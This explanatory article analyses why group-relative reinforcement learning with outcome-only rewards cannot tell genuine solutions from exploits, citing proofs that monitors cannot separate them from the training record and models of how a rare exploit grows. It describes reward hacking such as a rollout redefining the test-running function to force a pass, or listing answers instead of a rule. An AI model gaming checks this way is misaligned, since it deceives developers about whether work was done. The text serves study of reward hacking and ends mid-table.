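# Why outcome-only group-relative training cannot tell a rare genuine solution from a rare exploit

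## How outcome-only group-relative training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task several times, a program called the verifier passes or fails each attempt, and an update to the model makes the passing attempts more probable. Researchers call the model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is a complete response sampled from the policy during training. For mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with an answer key. For code, it runs the submission against unit tests, which call the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values.

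The reward in this kind of training is often outcome-only, meaning it depends on whether the finished rollout passes, not on how it got there. A rollout that does the task therefore earns the same reward as one that gets the verifier to return a pass without doing the task. This matters most when passes are rare, because the most common training algorithm gives a large weight to a lone pass in a group of failures.

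### Origins

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to Tülu 3, a recipe for training language models after pretraining. The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves memory and computation by replacing this network's prediction with the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt.

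DeepSeekMath computed rewards with a separate neural network that scored the responses. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced that network with rules that compared mathematics answers with the known answer and ran competition code on predefined test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside designated tags. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. During training, the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam.

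### One training step

A GRPO step on one prompt begins with the policy generating a group of G rollouts. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question. DeepSeek-R1 used 16, with 32 questions in each step. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and a formula converts the rewards into advantages. The advantage Aᵢ is the number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update moves the probability of rollout i:

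Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Subtracting the group's mean reward gives a pass a small advantage when most of the group passed and a large one when most of it failed. Dividing by the standard deviation puts groups of different difficulty on a common scale.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each in turn. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a passing rollout contains a false start, some comments and one decisive idea, the update pushes up the probabilities of all their tokens with the same coefficient.

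Two other terms restrain the update. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing a probability relative to the policy that generated the rollouts. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, keeps the policy close to a reference model. Both terms depend on the policy's probabilities, and neither indicates whether a rollout did the task.

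### A group of eight

For example, a policy might produce eight rollouts for a coding task, seven of which fail the tests. The eighth might contain a correct algorithm and pass because its outputs are right. Or it might contain a program that does not solve the task but defines a function with the same name as the one that runs the tests. The new function replaces the original and returns without checking anything, so the system records a pass.

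| | Eighth rollout is a correct algorithm | Eighth rollout overwrites the test function |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Group mean | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Advantage of the passing rollout | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of each failing rollout | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Does the intended task | Yes | No |

Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the size of the update from such a reward list in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Each rollout has a gradient, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters most increases that rollout's log-probability. If k of the G rollouts pass, the update (ignoring clipping and the KL penalty) is the average gradient of the passing rollouts minus that of the failing ones, all multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. With one pass in eight, the multiplier is 0.331 in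 both versions.

The two versions do update the parameters in different directions, because making an algorithm more probable requires different changes from making a redefined test function more probable. That difference comes from the text of the rollout, and no term in the reward depends on whether the text solves the task. Bay and Yearick remark that "GRPO does not decide truth by itself". *DeepSeekMath* had already listed full trust in the reward signal as a weakness of existing methods. Its example was PRM800K, a data set of reasoning steps labelled by trained annotators, in which about 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

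The rarer a pass is, the more weight it gets. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) writes the advantage of a pass as √((1 − p)/p) and that of a failure as −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success probability on the prompt. The two are equal in size at p = 1/2, but at p = 1/8 a pass counts seven times as much as a failure. A lone pass in a group of size G has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. This weighting helps the policy learn from hard problems it rarely solves, and can turn a rare behaviour into a common one over many steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that the mathematics holds for any binary reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

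However, a rare behaviour must first appear in a group. When all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, the standard deviation is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If a policy finds a passing response 1 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its groups of eight will contain no pass. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

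Dr. GRPO, a well-known variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division by the standard deviation, which rescales the advantages in the example to +0.875 and −0.125. Another well-known variant, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, so it would keep the group in the example. Neither variant distinguishes the correct algorithm from the overwritten test function.

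The original GRPO objective can reinforce a genuine solution and an exploit by different amounts if their lengths differ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* traces this bias to dividing each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, which gives a short passing rollout a stronger push per token than a long one with the same advantage. If overwriting the test function takes fewer tokens than writing the algorithm, the exploit gets the stronger push, but a short correct program would benefit in the same way.

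### What a pass can mean

A rollout that passes the verifier is a genuine solution if it does the intended task and an accepted error if it does not. The hacked share is the fraction of passing rollouts that are accepted errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how training changes the mix of genuine solutions and accepted errors, and prove that no analysis of the training record alone can make up for the verifier's inability to distinguish them.

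Some accepted errors are accidents. A program that mishandles an empty list will pass if no test contains an empty list. Test suites are often small enough for this to happen. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and saw measured pass rates fall by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent. They also cite a check of MBPP, another Python benchmark, whose original tests accepted 15.3 percent of a base model's samples that extended tests rejected. Only about half of those passes turned out to be wrong, so stricter tests can also reject correct programs.

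An exploit is a way to get wrong answers accepted that the policy can learn to repeat. For example, the same few lines that overwrite a test function will work on any task that uses the same test code. A missed edge case transfers less easily, because a wrong program for another task passes only if that task's tests also miss its error. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's false acceptance exploitable when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. By this definition, exploitability depends on the policy as well as the verifier, and a loophole that the policy never samples has no effect on training. In any single update, an accidental false acceptance and an exploit receive the same advantage if their groups have the same pattern of rewards.

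A harder case is a correct final answer reached by wrong reasoning, as when a mathematics rollout makes two mistakes that cancel out. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether this is a genuine solution depends on what the designer wanted. The rollout has succeeded if the intended task was only to produce the right answer, but its pass is an error if the task included valid reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) were concerned enough about lucky answers in mathematics to read the reasoning behind a subset of answers by hand. For code they relied on the tests, because guesses almost never pass a full suite. That is reasonable for guessing, but a program can also pass by replacing the tests.

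### Measuring success

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled response passes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses does. The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen and colleagues. For each problem they generate n samples, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn from the n, without replacement, all fail. Averaging over problems gives the reported score. The authors used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100.

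The formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which uses c/n as an estimate of pass@1, underestimates pass@k on average. With ten samples, one pass and k = 5, it gives 0.41, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.50.

Large values of k reveal abilities that single attempts mostly miss. Codex, Chen and colleagues' code model, solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with 100. One problem shown in their paper had a pass probability of only 0.005 per sample, or a pass@100 of about 39 percent. Yue and colleagues extended the measure from code to all tasks with verifiable rewards, to compare what a model can solve before and after training. The comparison can show sharpening, in which training moves probability onto responses the model could already produce, so pass@1 rises but no new problems become solvable. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of sharpening when it found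 that GRPO improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

Both scores count whatever the verifier accepts. A policy that overwrites the test function on every task has a pass@1 of 100 percent. So we need to distinguish the proxy reward, which the verifier assigns, from the true reward, which it would assign if it judged the intended task without error. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the average proxy reward is the probability of a genuine solution plus the probability of an accepted error, while the average true reward is just the probability of a genuine solution.

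A policy that produces genuine solutions 40 percent of the time and no accepted errors has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.40. A second policy that produces genuine solutions 30 percent of the time and accepted errors 60 percent of the time has a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true reward of 0.30. Training on the proxy favours the second policy. Moya and colleagues, following a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, call a proxy reward hackable when it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

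### Why outcome rewards seemed hard to game

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards partly to guard against reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited during large-scale training. A neural reward model gives a score to any text, which leaves a lot of room for bad responses to score highly. Checking responses against an answer key leaves much less. The paper's discussion of limitations treats reward hacking as a problem for tasks such as writing, where there is no reliable rule for scoring responses.

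Gupta and Joshi describe a widespread assumption that verifiable rewards are difficult to game, and quote an earlier survey's argument that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Mroueh more cautiously called these rewards "less prone" to hacking, and noted that the Tülu 3 team had already seen models hack simple verifiable constraints on the output when the KL penalty was weak.

The argument about compilers is correct but too narrow, because a compiler establishes only that a program is valid code. Judging whether the program does its task depends on a finite list of tests and on the software that runs them, and that software may share an environment with the submission.

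Developers have begun to address this problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software tasks where the tests ran in a separate environment from the model's, so that changes to the model's environment could not carry over directly into the verifier. The developers also removed later commit history and other files that could expose the reference solution. A second model then examined each submission that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. In the group of eight, a correct verdict from such a judge would change the exploit's reward from 1 to 0. All eight rewards would then be equal, and the group would produce no update. The reward would also depend on both the tests and the judge, which has its own error rate.

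## Proof that the training record cannot separate solutions from exploits

With the second judge, the reward in Beam's training included information that the tests did not provide. Moya and colleagues prove that any guarantee against accepted errors requires extra information of this kind. They consider an observer who has everything that ordinary RLVR produces, including the text of every rollout and the policy's parameters at every step. Even this observer has no guaranteed way to detect that accepted errors exist, identify them, or reduce their number without also losing genuine solutions.

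The argument starts from the expected proxy reward, J. As long as the verifier never rejects correct work, J is the probability of a genuine solution, g, plus the probability of an accepted error, h, both averaged over prompts:

J = p = g + h

where p is the probability of a pass. Neither J nor its gradient depends on which of the passing responses are correct. Training can still change the split between g and h, because genuine solutions and accepted errors share the policy's parameters, and Moya and colleagues derive a separate condition for the hacked share to grow.

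### The record and the compatible assignments

The training record, Lₜ, contains the prompts, sampled responses and verdicts up to time t, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything else computable from these. Moya and colleagues defined the record this broadly so that poor logging could not explain their result. It excludes only information about correctness from sources other than the verifier.

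Correctness is a fixed function c(x, y), which equals 1 if response y does the task in prompt x and 0 if it does not. The verdict R(x, y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A correctness assignment is compatible with the verifier if it never marks a rejected response as correct:

C(R) = {c′ : c′(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) for every prompt x and response y}

Compatible assignments all label the rejected responses the same way, but they can label the accepted ones correct or incorrect in any combination. With n accepted responses, there are 2ⁿ compatible assignments. One is c = R, under which every accepted response is correct.

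### Two accepted rollouts

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic puzzle in which two very different answers can pass. The prompt lists trains, the colours of their cars and their directions. Train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The task is to find a rule that explains which trains go east.

Rollout A answers that a train goes east if it has a red car. Rollout B answers that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. The verifier checks only whether an answer gives the right directions for the listed trains, so it accepts both.

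Suppose the policy produces A with probability 0.06 and B with probability 0.02, and no other response passes. A group of eight contains A, B and six failures. The table shows this group under three compatible assignments.

| | Only A is correct | Only B is correct | Both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on A and B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
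| Advantage of A | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of B | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Probabilities of A and B | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.06, 0.02 |
| Pass probability p | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| *Genuine solutions, g* | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| *Accepted errors, h* | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| *Hacked share* | 25% | 75% | 0% |

Every number in the record is the same in all three columns. Only the three rows in italics differ, and they cannot be calculated from the other rows. The next training step does not separate the three cases either, because the same advantages multiply the same gradients. The parameters therefore move to the same new values, and the policy samples its next group from the same distribution.

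The middle column would be the natural one if the task were to record the directions of these particular trains, because a claim about red cars would then go beyond the request. It looks perverse here because the prompt asked for a rule. The same verifier could be used for both tasks and would return the same verdicts.

### Detecting that accepted errors exist

A monitor is an algorithm that reads the record and assesses whether hacking is taking place. Proposition 4.1 compares two cases. In one, c = R and there are no accepted errors. In the other, the truth is some compatible assignment c₁ under which the current policy has a positive chance of producing an accepted error. The proposition states that

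Law(Lₜ | c = R) = Law(Lₜ | c = c₁)

where Law means the probability distribution of the record.

The proof compares two training runs, one for each case, by induction on training steps. Both runs start with the same policy and use the same random draws. If their records agree up to step n, both runs choose the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier is the same program in both, so it returns the same verdict, which leads to the same update, and the records also agree at step n + 1.

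A deterministic monitor gives the same output for the same record, so it raises an alarm in both cases or in neither. If the monitor or training process uses randomness, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate when averaged over the random draws. A monitor that raises an alarm in 95 percent of runs with accepted errors will also raise one in 95 percent of the matching runs without accepted errors.

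The induction holds for any update rule, including GRPO's, as long as the update uses no outside information about correctness. Under the same condition, it also covers extra verifier queries chosen based on earlier results.

### Labelling an accepted rollout

An observer might know from experience that a verifier has loopholes. This knowledge rules out c = R, which is the last column of the table, but leaves the other two. Proposition 4.2 uses such a pair. Take any assignment c₁ under which the policy can produce both genuine solutions and accepted errors, and define

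c₂ = R − c₁

Both assignments equal 0 on rejected responses. On accepted responses, c₂ is the opposite of c₁, so the genuine solutions under one assignment are the accepted errors under the other. Both assignments are compatible with the verifier, and accepted errors exist under both.

The two runs again produce identical records, so a monitor must give any accepted rollout the same label in each. That label is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, which means that

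Pr(wrong label | c₁) + Pr(wrong label | c₂) = 1

At least one of these probabilities is therefore 1/2 or more. For every monitor and every accepted rollout, there is a compatible assignment containing accepted errors under which the monitor mislabels that rollout at least half the time. A fair coin mislabels it exactly half the time under both assignments, so no analysis of the record has a better worst case. Even knowing that the hacked share was exactly 50 percent would not help if A and B were equally likely.

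Moya and colleagues illustrated this with a small neural network that chose among 48 responses to each of eight prompts. They trained it once on the verifier's reward, starting from a hacked share of 30 percent, and then scored that run under three sets of correctness labels. The acceptance curve was the same under all three. Correctness eventually fell under the original labels, but it rose when they counted every accepted response as correct and when they swapped the labels of the accepted solutions and exploits.

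### Reducing errors without losing solutions

A correction might reduce the total probability of accepted errors even if it mislabelled some of them, so Proposition 4.2 does not settle whether control is possible. Proposition 4.3 deals with this using gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the parameters θ move continuously along the exact gradient of expected reward. A controller reads the record and adds a correction u(t):

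dθ/dt = ∇J + u(t)

Moya and colleagues call the control selective if dh/dt < 0 and dg/dt ≥ 0 whenever h > 0. Without the second condition, the problem would be much easier because a controller could suppress everything the verifier accepts. They target h instead of the hacked share because the share can fall while h is still rising, if g rises faster.

The proof applies one controller under c₁ and c₂. The records are the same, so the controller makes the same corrections and the policy follows the same path, but g and h are swapped. If only A is correct, selective control requires the probability of B to fall and the probability of A not to fall. If only B is correct, it requires the reverse, so no path can meet both requirements. For example, suppose a controller moves A from 0.06 to 0.09 and B from 0.02 to 0.01. This is a success if A is the genuine solution, but if B is, the controller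 has increased the rate of accepted errors by 50% and halved the rate of genuine solutions.

The proposition concerns the direction of change at each moment, but swapping the labels also rules out the weaker guarantee that, by the end of training, accepted errors will be rarer and genuine solutions no rarer. Both runs end with the same policy, so a controller that meets this guarantee under one labeling violates it under the other by making genuine solutions rarer.

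### How much the worst case proves

These results show that for any method, there is some compatible assignment on which it fails. As Moya and colleagues point out, this does not imply that every monitor fails on every task. C(R) contains some very strange assignments, such as one in which a program is correct but the same program with a renamed variable is not. Nobody who set the task would take this possibility seriously. If background knowledge excludes an assignment that a proof relies on, the proof no longer applies.

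An older theorem has the same structure and the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. They paired each possible true reward function with its reverse, using a corruption that makes the observed rewards identical. A policy that does well under one does badly under the other, so every policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best possible policy) is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. They called this result "not surprising", because allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

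The impossibility in Propositions 4.1 to 4.3 follows in a few lines once C(R) admits every labelling of the accepted responses. The propositions are useful because they show that a remedy must exclude some of these labellings.

Knowing that very few states have corrupt rewards may not be enough to learn the true reward. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two such states, and found that agents whose beliefs include this limit can still do almost as badly as possible. The agents could observe a state's reward only from that state, so nothing contradicted a corrupt reading. An agent can learn the true reward if it can also observe each state's reward from one safe state. Observing it from more than 2n states also works if at most n of them are corrupt, because a majority vote must then be right.

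The propositions also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but real checkers sometimes do. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker configurations on mathematics answers rewritten without changing their meaning. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. In the default configuration of one widely used library, 93 percent of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end of the answer.

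Dropping the assumption does not rescue the observer. If some rejected responses may be correct, there are more possible assignments than before, and the indistinguishable pairs are still among them. The assumption matters more for attempts at a cure. With it, any change that lowers h while keeping p steady must raise g. Without it,

g = p − h + Pr(correct but rejected)

and g can fall because the policy is producing fewer of the correct answers that the verifier rejects.

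### A person reading the log could often tell

A person who opened the log would see at once that rollout B is a list and not a rule, just as a programmer would recognize code that overwrites a test function. This is compatible with the propositions because the reader knows things that the record does not contain. The prompt's words are in the record, but nothing in the record establishes that a response counts as correct only if it does what those words ask. The reader supplies that connection, along with an understanding of what a rule is.

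Helff and colleagues turned this understanding into a program that renames the trains but keeps their colours. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, while the list fails because it uses the old names. The check separates A from B by getting new verdicts from a different verifier. Reanalysing the old verdicts could not have separated them.

In one case from Xin's audit, telling right answers from wrong ones depends on the reader knowing what the numbers represent. The checker accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 and would also accept 3.1416 for 3.14159. A reader who knows that the first number is a count and the second an approximation to π will reject 10,001 and accept 3.1416, although the checker treats them alike.

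Language models can also act as readers. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, GPT-5 judged solutions to unambiguous problems with one false positive and no known false negatives. But many judges missed hacks on an ambiguous problem with an incorrect test case. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models usually quoted specific code when they successfully detected a hack, and that comparing the behaviour with legitimate alternatives also helped. A judge can make that comparison only if it already has some idea of what a legitimate solution looks like.

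Such knowledge is fallible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two language models judge whether agents had used them. The judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. But in a small comparison with human labels, each judge matched the human on only 19 of 25 clear cases. The comparison focused on disagreements, so it probably understates the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

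A harder version of the objection is that the record includes the policy's parameters, which encode a great deal about rules, programs and cheating from pretraining. A monitor could therefore use the policy to judge its own rollouts without outside information. But the initial policy is the same under c₁ and c₂, so its judgements will be the same too, and wrong under one of them. Trusting these judgements means assuming that pretraining has made them track correctness. That may well be a reasonable assumption, but it restricts the possible assignments just as a human reader's knowledge does, and the verifier's rewards cannot confirm it.

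### More data and tighter limits

Sampling more rollouts gives a better estimate of p, but even the exact value of p gives only one equation, g + h = p, for two unknowns. Repetition does not average out the errors either, because the test suites used to reward code accept the same wrong programs every time they appear, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) notes.

Different random seeds produce different rollouts, but each seed produces matching records under c₁ and c₂. Running more seeds therefore does not help distinguish the two assignments.

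Statistical corrections for unreliable verifiers do not contradict this. Gupta and Joshi explain that these methods need the verifier's error rates, which researchers have estimated from labelled examples or by sending some responses to a second verifier. The methods also assume that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. In one study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, a correction failed even with the true rates.

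Limiting how far the policy can move does provide some protection. Suppose that gradient flow starts at the reference policy with pass probability p₀, and that a penalty with weight β applies to the KL divergence K. Moya and colleagues show that

K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β and |h − h_ref| ≤ √(K/2)

where h_ref is the reference policy's probability of an accepted error. If h_ref is small and the penalty is strong, accepted errors must remain rare. However, the second inequality holds for any fixed set of responses, including the genuine solutions. At K = 0.005, no set can gain or lose more than 0.05. If the reference produces a rare solution 1 percent of the time and a rare exploit 1 percent of the time, neither can rise above 6 percent. A limit tight enough to keep the exploit rare also prevents training from making the solution reliable.

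A penalty of this kind limits the size of a change, not its direction. Moya and colleagues give an example with two accepted responses, one correct and one wrong. The current policy favours the correct one more strongly than the reference did, so a penalty that restores the reference's ratio between them makes errors more common.

They also tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, in a small simulation where correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses were equally likely at the start. With no penalty, training steadily lowered the probability of one accepted group and raised that of the other, so it was selective at every recorded time under one labelling of the two groups and never under the opposite one. At the highest of the four penalty weights, updates were never selective under the first labelling and were selective less than 25 percent of the time under the second.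 No update at any weight was selective under both.

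## Mathematical models of which rewarded behaviour grows

Training can change the share of passing answers that are exploits, even though that share cannot be measured from the verifier's verdicts. Two behaviours that earn the same reward may grow at different rates, because an update also depends on how common each behaviour is, how often it passes on other prompts and which parameters it uses. Four recent models simplify training in different ways and predict different outcomes for a rare exploit.

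One example for comparing the models is a prompt on which a policy produces a genuine solution 1 percent of the time, an exploit 0.1 percent of the time, and a failing response otherwise. The pass probability is 1.1 percent, and the hacked share, the fraction of passing responses that are exploits, is about 9 percent.

### Exact optimization keeps the hacked share fixed

Mroueh models GRPO as a series of rounds. Each round finds the policy that maximizes the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, π_ref. The advantages depend on p, the pass probability in the previous round. This problem has an exact solution:

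πₙ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(A(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A(y) is the usual advantage of response y, except that Mroueh adds a small constant ε to the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), to prevent division by zero.

On a given prompt, A(y) has only two possible values. Each round therefore multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by the same factor, m. If the reference policy produces genuine solutions with probability g and accepted errors with probability h, the new hacked share is

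mh / (mg + mh) = h / (g + h)

which is the share it started with. Mroueh does not divide accepted responses into genuine solutions and errors, but the result follows directly from the formula.

The pass probability obeys a recursion:

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

Each round sets the odds of passing to the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(1/(βσ)), where σ is (apart from ε) the standard deviation of the reward in the previous round. A low pass rate makes σ small and the multiplier large. In the example, with β = 0.1, one round raises the pass rate from 1.1 percent to almost 100 percent. Genuine solutions rise from 1 percent to about 91 percent and the exploit from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, so both become about 91 times as likely.

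With β = 2, acceptance oscillates and then settles at about 7 percent instead of approaching 1, but the exploit still accounts for one accepted response in eleven. Mroueh proves that any limit is higher than the reference policy's pass rate, as long as that rate is neither 0 nor 1. In a training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a model with half a billion parameters improved from 21 to 37.5 percent. Its success rate rose quickly to 1 on some test problems, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on problems the model had never solved.

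The constant share depends on the strong assumption that training can adjust the probability of every response separately and finds the exact optimum each time. The model also leaves out clipping. Mroueh allows for some error, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. If the errors add up to δ, the pass probability ends within 2δ of the exact limit. This guarantee is less useful for a small part of the accepted set. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when acceptance is close to 1, but it could move the exploit from 9 percent to 4 or 14 percent.

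The exploit share of accepted responses can change across the whole training set even if it stays constant on every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The policy passes the first 50 percent of the time, always with genuine solutions, and the second 1 percent of the time, always with an exploit. Exploits make up about 2 percent of accepted responses at first, and about half once the policy passes both prompts nearly every time. As Moya and colleagues note, the overall exploit share weights each prompt by its pass probability, so it rises when training raises the pass rate on prompts where exploits are the main way to pass.

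### Ordinary gradients favour the more common behaviour

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues reach a different result for behaviours with equal rewards. They group the possible responses to a prompt into modes, or recurring ways of answering it. Each mode has an adjustable score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

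Their model takes the form of a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability of mode i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the probability-weighted average fitness. If fitness were simply the advantage, two modes with equal rewards would grow by the same percentage, so their ratio would not change, as in Mroueh's model.

An ordinary gradient step also raises the logits of common rewarded modes faster than those of rare ones, because common modes appear in more rollouts. A mode's fitness is proportional to pᵢAᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability and Aᵢ is its average advantage.

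Let yⱼ be the share of mode j among all the equally rewarded modes. Rad and colleagues show that

dyⱼ/dt = κyⱼ(yⱼ − Σyᵢ²)

where κ is positive while the policy is learning. With two modes, the larger share is always above the sum of squares and the smaller one always below it. The larger share therefore grows towards 1 and the smaller one shrinks towards 0. Rad and colleagues call this "winner-take-all".

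An exploit that always passes counts as one of the equally rewarded modes. In the example, the genuine solution starts ten times as common as the exploit, so it comes to dominate. If all the failures belong to a single mode, the genuine solution has risen from 1 percent to almost 99 percent by the time acceptance reaches 99 percent, while the exploit has barely changed, with a probability of about 0.12 percent. In Mroueh's model, the exploit would have a probability of 9 percent at the same acceptance rate.

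The result is just as extreme if the starting probabilities are reversed and the verifier and rewards stay the same. An exploit that starts at 1 percent rises to almost 99 percent, while a genuine solution that starts at 0.1 percent stays there.

The two models differ because they use different kinds of update. Rad and colleagues point out that shares would not shift under a natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The rescaling removes the extra factor of pᵢ. Their equations describe the average effect of many small steps. Real groups add random variation, which they compare to genetic drift. This variation shrinks as 1/√G, where G is the group size. If a genuine solution and an exploit start out about equally common, it could decide which becomes more common.

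### How an average error rate hides an exploit

Rad and colleagues' main result concerns verifiers that make mistakes. They summarize a verifier by

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct response, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are independent of correctness has J = 0. (This J is unrelated to the expected reward that Moya and colleagues call J.)

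The average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If b is the total probability of wrong responses, it changes at the rate

db/dt = −η(J/σ) · b²(1 − b)² · (Σyᵢ² + Σzⱼ²)

where η is the learning rate, and yᵢ and zⱼ are the shares of each mode among correct and wrong responses. Everything apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as J is positive, in this model, errors by the verifier slow learning down without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues' training runs with randomly flipped verdicts matched the predicted directions.

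This conclusion holds only if every wrong mode has the same chance of passing, as with random flips. A reliable exploit violates this assumption because it passes far more often than other wrong responses. In the example, 99 percent of responses are wrong, and about one in a thousand of these is the exploit, so the false-positive rate is about 0.1 percent. If the verifier accepts every correct response, J is about 0.999, and the equation predicts that wrong responses will disappear almost as quickly as they would with a perfect verifier.

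A mode's average advantage depends on its own pass rate. If modes i and j pass with rates aᵢ and aⱼ, their average advantages differ by (aᵢ − aⱼ)/σ. The exploit and the genuine solution both have a pass rate of 1, so their average advantages are equal. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine solutions, the exploit has the higher average advantage, even though J is still about 0.95.

J also changes with the policy. Training removes the ordinary failures first, so the exploit makes up a growing share of the wrong responses that remain. The false-positive rate is 50 percent and J is 0.5 when the exploit accounts for half of them, and J reaches zero when it is the only wrong response left. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to vary over time, but a developer would have to keep measuring them on the current policy. At the start of training, a random sample of 1,000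 wrong responses would contain only about one exploit.

### A race across many prompts

Both models so far treat each prompt separately. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) instead describes a policy as a mixture of strategies that the policy uses on many prompts. The paper is mainly about why gains in pass@1 can reduce pass@k, but its model can also describe competition between an exploit and honest work.

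Strategy j has an average success rate fⱼ across the training prompts. Liu assumes natural-gradient updates, under which the logit of each strategy changes at a rate equal to fⱼ minus the policy's average success rate. The average shifts every logit equally, so it cancels out when softmax converts them to probabilities. The probability of strategy j after time t is

wⱼ(t) ∝ wⱼ(0) · exp(fⱼt)

which mathematicians call an exponential tilt. The time t is a measure of accumulated training pressure and does not correspond to a fixed number of steps.

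Now let a policy use an exploit in 0.1 percent of its attempts and work honestly in the rest. The exploit always passes, and an honest attempt passes with a fixed probability s. If the verifier accepts honest attempts only when they are correct, then

exploit attempts / honest attempts = (0.001/0.999) · exp((1 − s)t)

The two are equally common when (1 − s)t = ln 999, or about 6.9.

| Honest pass rate, s | Time until exploits are half of all passes | Time until exploits are half of all attempts | Proxy reward at the later time | True reward at the later time |
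|---|---|---|---|---|
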